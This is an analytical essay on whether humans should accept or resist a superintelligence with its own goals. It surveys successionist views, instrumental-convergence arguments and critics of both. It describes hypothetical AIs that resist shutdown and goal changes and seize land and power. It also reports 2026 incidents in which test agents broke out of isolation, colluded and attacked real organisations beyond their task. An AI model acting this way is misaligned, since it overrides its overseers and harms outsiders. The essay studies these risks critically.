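# Should humans fear or accept a superintelligence that pursues its own purposes?

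## What exactly is being disputed?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking and planning. Nobody has built one yet, though AI companies are trying. Philosophers, AI researchers and people in the industry disagree about how humans should regard a superintelligence that pursues its own purposes and prevails whenever they conflict with human ones. Some conclude that people should accept this outcome or even welcome it. Others consider the central danger of the technology to be a powerful system that gives no weight to people.

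In a hypothetical case, a company builds a superintelligence whose only purpose turns out to be calculating the digits of pi without end. More machines yield more digits, but they need land and electricity, so the system earns money, buys power stations and farmland, and covers the farmland with solar panels and computing halls. It wins the lawsuits that farmers bring and foresees attempts to switch it off. After some years, too little land remains to grow food and too little power to run hospitals. Many people die, although the system was never hostile to them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists endless calculation of pi among the aims that an artificial mind could have, and argues that a system with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

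Indifference here means giving no weight to human welfare or wishes, without any hostility. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that a truly indifferent system would still destroy life on Earth, and points to the energy stored in living things, which animals already use when they eat plants and one another. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) compares the position humans might be in to that of hornets whose nest someone destroys without much worry. Stock does not believe the doomsday forecasts, and his comparison fits only roughly, because a person who destroys a hornet nest usually wants to be rid of the hornets, whereas the pi calculator has a use for the ground under the farm and no view about the farmer.

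Calculating pi is the system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, while buying land is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means. People have both kinds of goals. In Bostrom's example, almost everyone who files a tax return does so only because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of things they care about. Bostrom also argues that very different final goals give reason to pursue many of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, it matters little that the system's final goal is calculating pi.

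Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals agree with what its makers, or humanity, want. The company in the example failed at this task, so its system is misaligned. An aligned superintelligence could still have final goals and pursue them with great force, but human wishes would have shaped those goals.

If a superintelligence pursues its own goals, "human loss" can mean either extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer decide their own future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having largely been in the driver's seat throughout history, setting its own goals and achieving them. A disempowered humanity would have lost that position, even if it were well fed and housed. Succession is a broader idea, in which control over the future passes from humans to AI systems, with or without human extinction. It could happen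 by force, as in the example, by gradual delegation, or by a deliberate handover to a system that treats people kindly. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, traces the worry to an older anxiety that humanity may be making successors when it meant to make servants.

### The argument for acceptance

The case for accepting human loss has four steps:

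1. A superintelligence will have purposes of its own.
2. Intelligences achieve their purposes in proportion to their capability.
3. So where the purposes of a superintelligence conflict with human purposes, humans lose.
4. People should accept what comes about in this way, and not fear it.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, so a person can assess them without deciding what is good or who deserves what. The purposes in step 1 are final goals. Step 2 depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a more intelligent system is, almost by definition, better at finding ways to achieve its goals. Step 2 adds that this skill improves results in the world, which also depend on resources and a head start.

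Step 3 applies only when a superintelligence and humans are in conflict. The pi calculator and the farmers conflict because both need the same fields. A superintelligence that cared about human welfare would conflict with people less often and over smaller things, and it might lose nothing by giving way. To forecast human loss from step 3, one must also assume that a conflict will arise and that it will be over something people cannot do without.

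Step 4 is a different kind of claim because it is the only one that contains a "should". An engineer can calculate that a dam will burst on Thursday, but the calculation alone does not settle whether the villagers below ought to leave, reinforce the dam or accept the flood.

People often fail to separate forecast from evaluation. Yeni Şafak, in *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, relayed a report by the news site Axios in November 2026 that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humans "will and should" hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Those are two beliefs, and evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second. Anthropic disputed the report's portrayal of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* that turning governance over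 to AI is a terrible idea, and that even a real gain in efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination.

Many people who fear superintelligence agree with most of the factual claims in the case for accepting it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for halting the development of such systems. Much of their case rests on the claims that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. They repeat both claims in the online *Resources for Chapter 5*. In a passage that the magazine Arc quotes, they add that most of the things a mind could prefer do not involve happy, healthy people. Someone who favors accepting superintelligence could agree with all of this, but Yudkowsky and Soares take it as the reason not to build one.

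*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the fearful view. It begins with AI systems becoming much more competent than humans at making decisions. People then hand over most decisions to them wherever competence matters. The systems can also take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are skilled enough to manipulate situations. Humans thereby lose control of the future, and the argument concludes that a future humans do not control will be bad by human values. Apart from that conclusion, the argument is close to steps 1 to 3, though it relies more on delegation and less on open conflict. A person who favours acceptance could accept even the conclusion and answer that human values are not the only measure.

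The same split between facts and attitude appears in public debate. When the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave his reasons for thinking succession inevitable, his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed with all of them but was still concerned about such power passing so quickly to entities that nobody fully understands. In a November 2026 post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence is arriving. He also rejected handing society over to AI and urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

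Not everyone agrees on the facts, however. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects the scenario as a staple of science fiction with no support in a realistic understanding of the technology, and holds that advanced AI is likelier to save humanity than to destroy it. A reviewer in Lawfare takes a middle position, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, suspects that people project their own appetite for dominance onto machines with a quite different origin. AI Impacts itself records a counterargument to its list, that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that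 is far better than they are at some task. Chess players, for example, still control their own lives even though chess programs can beat all of them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, describes the dispute over AI as protector or successor as a disagreement about both what will happen and how to judge it. Someone who expects a protector has no loss to accept or fear. People who expect a loss, or think one likely enough to worry about, disagree largely about step 4.

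### Three things that acceptance can mean

The word "accept" in step 4 is ambiguous, and the argument changes with its meaning.

Resignation is the belief that nobody can prevent the loss. The owner of a house on a crumbling cliff may accept in this sense that the sea will take it. She still thinks the loss harms her, and she would save the house if she could. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and expects an AI to rule humanity permanently, benevolently if all goes well. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw nowhere else for humanity to go. He was more afraid that everyone might die.

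Permission is the belief that the loss wrongs nobody. A café owner who loses her customers to a better café across the street may be sorry about it, and may go bankrupt, but still admit that her rival was entitled to open. She may also cut her prices to compete. Applied to superintelligence, permission means that humans would have no grounds for complaint, though they could still resist. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes and rejects a more demanding view, that once AI is better and smarter than people, it would be parochial selfishness for them to get in its way.

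Endorsement is the belief that the outcome is good, as when a founder is happy to hand his firm to his daughter because she will run it better than he did. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella endorses succession conditionally. According to a magazine report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer that it, not humanity, determine the future of life. The view that people should welcome succession or help it along is called AI successionism, though the label is contested.

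A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. The man in Teslo's account is resigned but endorses nothing. Someone can also endorse succession without being resigned to it, and anyone campaigning for it more or less has to, because there is little point in helping along what will happen anyway. Endorsement can even come without permission. If a city unjustly seizes a family's land and builds an excellent hospital on it, a neighbour may be glad of the hospital and still think the city wronged the family.

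### Two things that pessimism can mean

"Pessimism" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a forecast that things will go badly for humans, or an attitude, the habit of expecting the worst and dwelling on it. A doctor who tells a patient that his tumour will probably kill him is making a pessimistic forecast, but she may be a cheerful person. A student with excellent marks who lies awake before every exam, sure of failing, has a pessimistic attitude, even though any sensible forecast would be that the student will pass.

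Yudkowsky and Soares forecast catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page of their book's online supplement, they describe themselves as realists by disposition, neither optimists nor pessimists. They consider themselves more hopeful than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They also believe that humanity can still halt the development of AI, and they offer a plan to prevent the loss they forecast, so they do not accept it in any of the three senses. Their self-description is weak evidence of their temperament, but their position is coherent, and their forecast should be judged on its arguments regardless of their temperament.

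The reverse combination also exists. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who uses the term "cheerful apocalyptics" for people in the industry who can contemplate AI subjugating, replacing or eliminating humanity without much distress. Such people can accept that the outcome would be bad for humans without being very troubled by it.

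### What could support the last step

Steps 1 to 3 contain no "should", so step 4 needs its own reason. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such views might spread, predicts ideologies that present humanity's replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Two of these could support step 4. A third possible support, which the essay doesn't list, concerns entitlement.

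The simplest argument, from inevitability, is that fear and resistance are wasted if succession will come whatever anyone does. It mainly supports resignation, although some people go on to a warmer attitude.

A different argument appeals to a right of the stronger. On this view, greater capability entitles its holder to prevail, so a superintelligence would be permitted to override human purposes. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's essay, includes a version of this argument in a question attributed to Sutton: if AI becomes smarter than people, and so can become more powerful, why shouldn't it?

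Endorsing a superintelligence that pursues its own purposes requires arguing that the result would be worthwhile. *The human biological advantage over AI* outlines and then dismisses the argument that humanity has made a world of plenty for some and of injustice and suffering for many, so perhaps something better should take the lead. Whether the result would be worthwhile depends on what the superintelligence pursues. Arguments from inevitability or a right of the stronger, if they held at all, would apply to the pi calculator as much as to any wiser system, but someone who appeals to worth would have to show that the digits of pi justified the loss of the farms.

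## Who says that humans should accept being surpassed, and what do they mean by it?

Much of the argument for acceptance is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to tools, treating the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. He argued that people, by continually improving their machines, were building the creature that would succeed them as the dominant one on Earth. Eventually, he wrote, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

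Butler did not expect this to be unpleasant, because the machines would need people to maintain them and would therefore look after people much as farmers look after livestock. He expected humans to lose power but not to die out. He acknowledged that machines, unlike living things, could not breed. They already helped to make other machines, but he thought it would be a long time before two machines could mate.

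Butler had no doubt that machines would one day hold the real supremacy, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the one in step 4. He recommended an immediate "war to the death" against them, in which people would destroy every machine and return to their primeval condition. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that only proved that human servitude had begun and that people had come to accept it.

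It is unclear how seriously Samuel Butler meant his letter. Integral World suggests it may be a little ironic. He was probably joking at least in part, since he told newspaper readers to give up every machine, which would presumably include the printing press. He later worked the letter into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have fought a civil war over machines and destroyed most of theirs. John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that Darwin took offence.

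### Turing, Moravec and de Garis

The mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 Manchester lecture on the subject, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

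Turing said very little about whether it would be good for machines to surpass humans. He expected resistance from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and added that even if this worked, humans as a species should feel greatly humbled. He was making a forecast, with some dry humour. He did not argue that the outcome would be good or that nobody could complain about it, though a reader can find resignation in his remarks.

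The roboticist Hans Moravec openly endorsed humans being surpassed in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that machines would match human complexity within the next century and then surpass it, and that the human race would be displaced by its own artificial offspring. He wanted people to be proud of these descendants because, as the title indicates, he saw them as humanity's children. Parents expect their children to outlive them and take over, and do not normally regard this as a defeat.

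Much depends on the comparison with children. Parents usually know their children well and have passed on much of what they care about. People also made the pi calculator, but few farmers would think of it as their child. The comparison is more plausible for Moravec's machines because they inherit human culture, though he had to assume that they would keep the parts worth keeping.

Moravec also described how individuals could join the machines. A robot surgeon would scan a person's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a computer simulation, until the whole mind ran on a machine. If this worked, the biological species could disappear without every person in it dying. Many later proposals for "merging" with AI rely on some version of this idea.

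Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a dispute over whether to build machines with godlike abilities would lead to a war this century in which billions of people would die. He called such a machine an "artilect", from "artificial intellect". The people he called Cosmists would want to build artilects, and those he called Terrans would try to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity.

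De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists and endorsed their project, but with serious misgivings. He thought the machines might wipe people out, so he accepted that the Terrans had strong grounds for opposing the project and understood why they would be prepared to kill to prevent that outcome. His view is less comfortable than Moravec's, and perhaps more candid.

### Positions in 2026

By 2026, there were events devoted to the idea. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", Daniel Faggella's name for the kind of AI he endorses. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the gathering that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and insisted that this was an option. Samuel remarks that this would be a normal thing to say in most circles.

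Carson was invited to the symposium and attended without agreeing with the view, so the attendance list is a poor guide to how many people hold it. Samuel opposes succession and calls for a new humanism before the successionists win. Outside the symposium, Richard Sutton and some effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, have also publicly defended succession.

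Elon Musk's position is less clear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer, loads the operating system, and then has nothing more to do. Musk plainly meant the comparison as a warning at the time.

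In October 2026 Musk used the phrase "biological bootloader" again in a post. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now suggested that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. This could be read as endorsement, because a bootloader has done its job once the larger program is running, whatever happens to it afterwards. Musk may also have meant, more mildly, that this would be one achievement humanity could be proud of, while still wanting people to be around to enjoy it.

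His other remarks that autumn favour the milder reading. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he told his biographer Walter Isaacson it seemed impossible for humans to stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he added. He also wanted fewer stories about murderous machines online, because AI systems learn from what people publish there. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he told a podcast on 1 December that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop. Musk seems resigned to the loss of control, but he has not accepted human extinction, since he hopes that the AI will be nice to people and tries to influence what it learns about them.

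Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in a 2017 blog essay, *The Merge*. He thought that superhuman AI would come unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that humans could either be its bootloader and then fade away or merge with it successfully. He expected two species that both wanted to dominate the planet to come into conflict, so he preferred that humans and AI form a single team. He thought merging could begin modestly, with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. The Nation (2026) quotes a bolder version from a 2016 interview, in which people upload their brains into the cloud ("I'd love that"), and reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his own brain uploaded when he dies.

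Merging is an attempt to avoid the argument's conclusion at step 3. If people become part of the superintelligence, its purposes no longer conflict with theirs, and nobody has a loss to accept. This works only if each person is still the same person after merging and has some say in what the superintelligence pursues. The Nation raises the practical question of who will own the computers. An uploaded person whose mind runs on a company's servers would depend on that company to be able to think.

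In 2026 Altman described what OpenAI makes as tools for people, "not entities to replace them". This does not strictly contradict his 2017 essay, since a person could build tools now and still expect humans to merge with AI later, but the emphasis differs. In 2017 he thought that humans could not both stay as they are and remain in charge, whereas the later statement suggests that they can. Any company with millions of customers would want to give such an assurance, so the statement is better evidence of OpenAI's public position than of what Altman expects.

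Late in 2026 much of the argument moved to "handoverism", which means planning to let AI systems take charge. Mowshowitz collects reactions from people close to the AI companies. The policy writer Dean Ball has called handoverism a "silent consensus". The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replies that opposing a handoff is easy in principle, but organisations give more and more of themselves to the technology whatever their original goal was. Ruxandra Teslo adds that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

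Roon and the people Teslo describes are expressing resignation, since someone who hopes to be stopped does not think the outcome is good. Mowshowitz believes that most AI leaders know the public does not want a handover but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a company can be heading for succession without anyone there endorsing it.

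Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a related complaint against Amodei, who says that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. It objects that the companies ask the public how to adjust the machine but never whether it should exist. This is a fair point about consent, but it does not show that Amodei secretly favours succession, since someone can impose a risk on others without wanting the harm to happen.

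### What the label leaves out

Altman's hopes for merging show why "AI successionism" is an awkward label. The philosopher Émile P. Torres objected in October 2026 that it hides a large group of people who reject replacement by AI, and so are not AI successionists, but who do want "posthumans" to supersede the human species. Posthumans would develop out of people through genetic engineering, brain implants or uploading. A critic who attacks only AI successionism may therefore mistake these people for defenders of humanity, although they too look forward to a world without humans as they are now.

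Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* separates two routes to a digital replacement for the species. People could upload themselves, or they could build separate, autonomous AI systems. As far as the article's author can tell, the investor Peter Thiel does not endorse building such systems as a replacement. The article also argues that uploading cannot work because selves cannot be duplicated. If a computer could hold a copy of a person, it argues, that person could be in two places at once, which makes no sense.

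That argument shows only that two simultaneous copies cannot both be the same individual as the original. It does not rule out that a person would survive as the only upload once the biological brain had stopped working, and some philosophers think that a sufficiently similar continuation would preserve what matters anyway. But if the article's conclusion is right, a population that uploads itself has died and left simulations behind, and the difference between the two routes largely disappears.

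Torres's objection is a good one when applied to the species, but the routes can differ a great deal for the people involved. Someone who chooses a brain implant at forty and another at sixty does not lose anything the way the farmers lose their fields to the pi calculator. The difference shrinks if people who refuse the implants can no longer earn a living, because the choice is then barely voluntary. It helps to ask anyone who favours a successor whether it would be a separate system or a changed human being, and whether people could decline.

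### How common is the view?

Nobody in this dispute has produced a reliable figure for how many people think humans should accept being replaced by AI. Tech Policy Press says the idea has become wildly popular in Silicon Valley over the past decade, and quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people working in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out people. Lanier knows the industry well, but he may remember startling conversations better than ordinary ones. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view is less common. It argues that people who build a technology they consider dangerous need a story in which they are still the heroes, and that most of them choose a milder story than this one, such as that it is better if the good guys build the technology first. This argument is plausible, but it comes without data.

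The evidence about particular companies is also thin. The Axios report on Anthropic relied on unnamed sources. As quoted by Obsolete, it also mentioned a product slide, disclosed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old and may have been meant as a joke, so it is weak evidence of what the company's staff believe now.

In *Why They Disagree*, a more systematic source, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong counted arguments made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They first released the paper in December 2025 and reran the analysis for a revision dated September 2026, which covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a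 third compared the results and settled on a final version. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

The researchers then grouped the chains of reasoning by their causal story. On whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, they found 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. An optimistic chain is not necessarily an argument for succession.

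| Argument in *Why They Disagree* | Classed as | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Machines carry Earth's life and the human legacy into space, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| Machines outlast fragile biological humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |

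The largest optimistic group is about AI protecting people rather than replacing them. The second and fourth rows contain almost the same forecast, that machines can survive where humans cannot. It counts as optimistic when the speaker cares most about preserving life or a legacy, and as pessimistic when the speaker stresses the end of biological intelligence. Elsewhere in the catalogue, one chain among hundreds comes close to endorsing replacement. Its speaker considers extinction caused by AI less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because AI might go on to do something interesting with the universe.

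Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, so the models seem to have represented what the guests said accurately. But the guests are not a random sample of people who build AI, because one host chose them and they were willing to talk about AI for three hours. One speaker can also supply several chains.

None of this reliably shows how many AI researchers welcome succession. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their answers are forecasts, and a researcher who gives a high probability may dread the outcome, feel resigned to it or look forward to it. A survey of these attitudes would need separate questions about resignation, permission and endorsement, and would need to specify the kind of successor.

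## Would a more capable but indifferent intelligence defeat human purposes?

The pi calculator takes the farmers' fields without any hostility toward the farmers. People who see indifference as the central danger of superintelligence think many other final goals, including ones that look harmless, would lead to much the same result. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

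In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, the computer scientist Omohundro imagines a robot that cares only about chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it's off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better. It would have both reasons even without a survival instinct or greed. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) points out that the robot should also resist anyone who tries to give it a different goal, because it would then play less chess.

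Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence covers a wide range of final goals, and even a modest goal may not limit how much a system does. One of his examples is a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, then build better instruments to check the count. Each check is less useful than the one before, but a system with resources to spare and no other goals has no reason to stop.

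According to the argument from indifference, a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them. People depend on land, water and energy, which the system could use for almost anything. If it gives no weight to what people lose, it will take these resources whenever they are worth more to it than the effort of taking them. It could also do harm without needing anything people have. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so enough data centers could make a region too hot for crops even if the system had no use for the farmland. Because people can switch machines off or build rival ones, even an indifferent system has a reason to act against them specifically.

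None of this depends on the system hating people. An indifferent system would be less dangerous than a hostile one in one respect, because it would leave people alone on an island if it had no use for the island and they couldn't harm it from there. But a very capable system could find uses for most places.

### Would it help if the system cared a little?

The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A system that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Similarly, a road builder who cares a little about newts will move a road twenty metres to spare their pond if moving it is cheap.

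A superintelligence that cared slightly about people might still not spare them if it had to give up too much to do so. It would probably start with the Earth's resources, and sparing people would require the greatest sacrifice at that stage, especially if they threatened to switch it off. It might also care about the wrong thing. A system that wanted the human species to continue might keep only a few thousand people in an enclosure, and one that valued human culture might keep only the libraries. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, but a system trained on human writing might well acquire some concern for them. Whether that would be enough to protect people depends on what the system cared about and when it had to act on that concern.

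### Would real systems behave like this?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals but doubts that this proves much. He distinguishes this from the claim that those agents are likely to pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

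Thorstad thinks a little misalignment is not enough to make a system dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He acknowledges that some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such systems were very simple. He also gave the language model GPT-4o a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Its answer was that it would refuse, for sensible moral reasons.

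This is better evidence of what the model understood than of what it would do, since people can understand why others object to fraud and still commit it. Thorstad is right, though, that the usefulness of power doesn't show that humanity would lose without some reason to think the system lacks the scruples that stop most people from robbing banks. The pi calculator lacks them because the example assumes it does. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is true, such a system is possible, but not necessarily likely.

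Philosophers have also tried to predict the behaviour of an agent whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models this ignorance by giving each possible outcome a random value between 0 and 1 and assuming that the agent maximises expected value. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if most such agents would have reason to pursue it.

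Suppose an agent has two options. One lets it choose freely among three outcomes, and the other commits it to a fourth. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that it will take the freer option. In this case, most agents would favour power, meaning the ability to bring about more outcomes. But if the two options lead to three outcomes each, with none in common, the odds are even, and knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict the choice. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face.

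The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that power, it could bring about almost anything its other options offer and much more, so nearly every final goal favours taking it. This result is uncomfortable because a superintelligence is the agent that would most plausibly have such a chance. However, Tarsney defends only one premise of the argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument.

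Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies agents with random desires and gets a more sceptical result. He finds that they tend to preserve their own desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power among the convergent goals. A critic can answer that acquiring resources puts an agent in a better position for later choices, so a model without later choices leaves out most of the reason to acquire them. Companies do not pick an AI system's goals at random, so these calculations show only which way a system might lean if training did not push it another way.

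Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether advanced systems will pursue goals in the way the argument for AI risk requires. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees, while a perfect maximiser with the same goal would buy up research laboratories and mines to make sure of it. No real system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard, and Grace thinks many useful systems could fall between the two by following learned patterns of behaviour. Such a system could be very good at making Walmart profitable without considering whether to take over the world for Walmart.

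Grace expects buyers to prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Many goals also have a short horizon. A chess player who only wants to win her current timed game should not spend the time raising money for a better chess computer. Seizing power also takes a lot of effort. Grace gives the example of her own wish for romance, which taking over the universe would help a little, but only in a very roundabout way.

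The point about how hard it is to seize power is the strongest of these, though it weakens as a system becomes more capable and seizing power gets easier. Her point about buyers has held up less well. In 2022 she could imagine a market that mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn one kind of input into another, but AI companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. These agents are still far from perfect maximisers, so her main question, how much goal-directedness makes a system dangerous, remains open.

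Grace also doubts that the goals would be bad enough. People's values differ somewhat, and a system whose values fell within that range might be no worse a ruler than a stranger. She disputes the claim that leaving out one human value, such as a dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. She argues that AI systems that draw faces do not forget the nose, as a child drawing from memory might, because they are trained on a great many faces and make smaller mistakes. This is a good reply if training shapes a system's goals as well as it shapes its drawings. But a bad goal is harder to see than a bad drawing, and may not show until the system has a chance to act on it. Grace accepts that a system could learn to fake the goals its makers wanted.

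### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

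Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported another case, in which Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reported that an OpenAI model with some of its safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, though nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

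These incidents make it hard to argue that AI systems only do what people ask. The agents adopted instrumental goals that nobody had approved and worked together to pursue them, harming outsiders in the process. Finding out how a test is scored helps with almost any goal that depends on passing it, so METR's account fits instrumental convergence quite well.

The attacks do not show that the agents had a final goal of their own. They may have been pursuing the task they were given with too little regard for its limits. Training might also have taught them to pursue high scores for their own sake, which would be a misaligned final goal. Their behaviour would look the same in either case. It is also unclear whether they were indifferent to the companies they attacked, because an agent could attack a real company it mistook for part of an exercise, even if it would never knowingly harm anyone.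 Hacking tests also encourage hacking, so a system given a different task, such as running a library, might never do anything similar.

This is relevant to step 1 of the argument for acceptance because it is evidence that capable systems can acquire purposes their makers did not intend, at least as means to other goals. It is much weaker evidence on whether a superintelligence would have a lasting purpose and pursue it against humanity.

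### How much does capability decide?

Step 2 says that intelligences achieve their purposes in proportion to their capability. Economists who study conflicts often use a simple formula that shows how much this leaves open. If humans have capability *h* and the AI has capability *a*, the human share of whatever they are fighting over is

h^r / (h^r + a^r).

The number *r* measures how decisive an advantage in capability is. At r = 0 it makes no difference, and each side gets half. Noughts and crosses is like this, since even a superintelligence could only draw against a competent player. At r = 1 each side's share is proportional to its capability. Above 1, the stronger side gets more than its proportion. Chess is more like this. At r = 1, an amateur would beat a program ten times as capable in one of every eleven games, but amateurs beat strong programs far less often than that.

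| AI capability | Human share at r = 0.5 | at r = 1 | at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times human | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 times human | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

"In proportion" therefore describes only the middle column, and nobody knows which column would apply to a struggle over farmland or the power supply. Laws and institutions also affect *r*. A court that applied property law faithfully would keep *r* low, because a field's owner would win against a more intelligent neighbour who had no claim to it.

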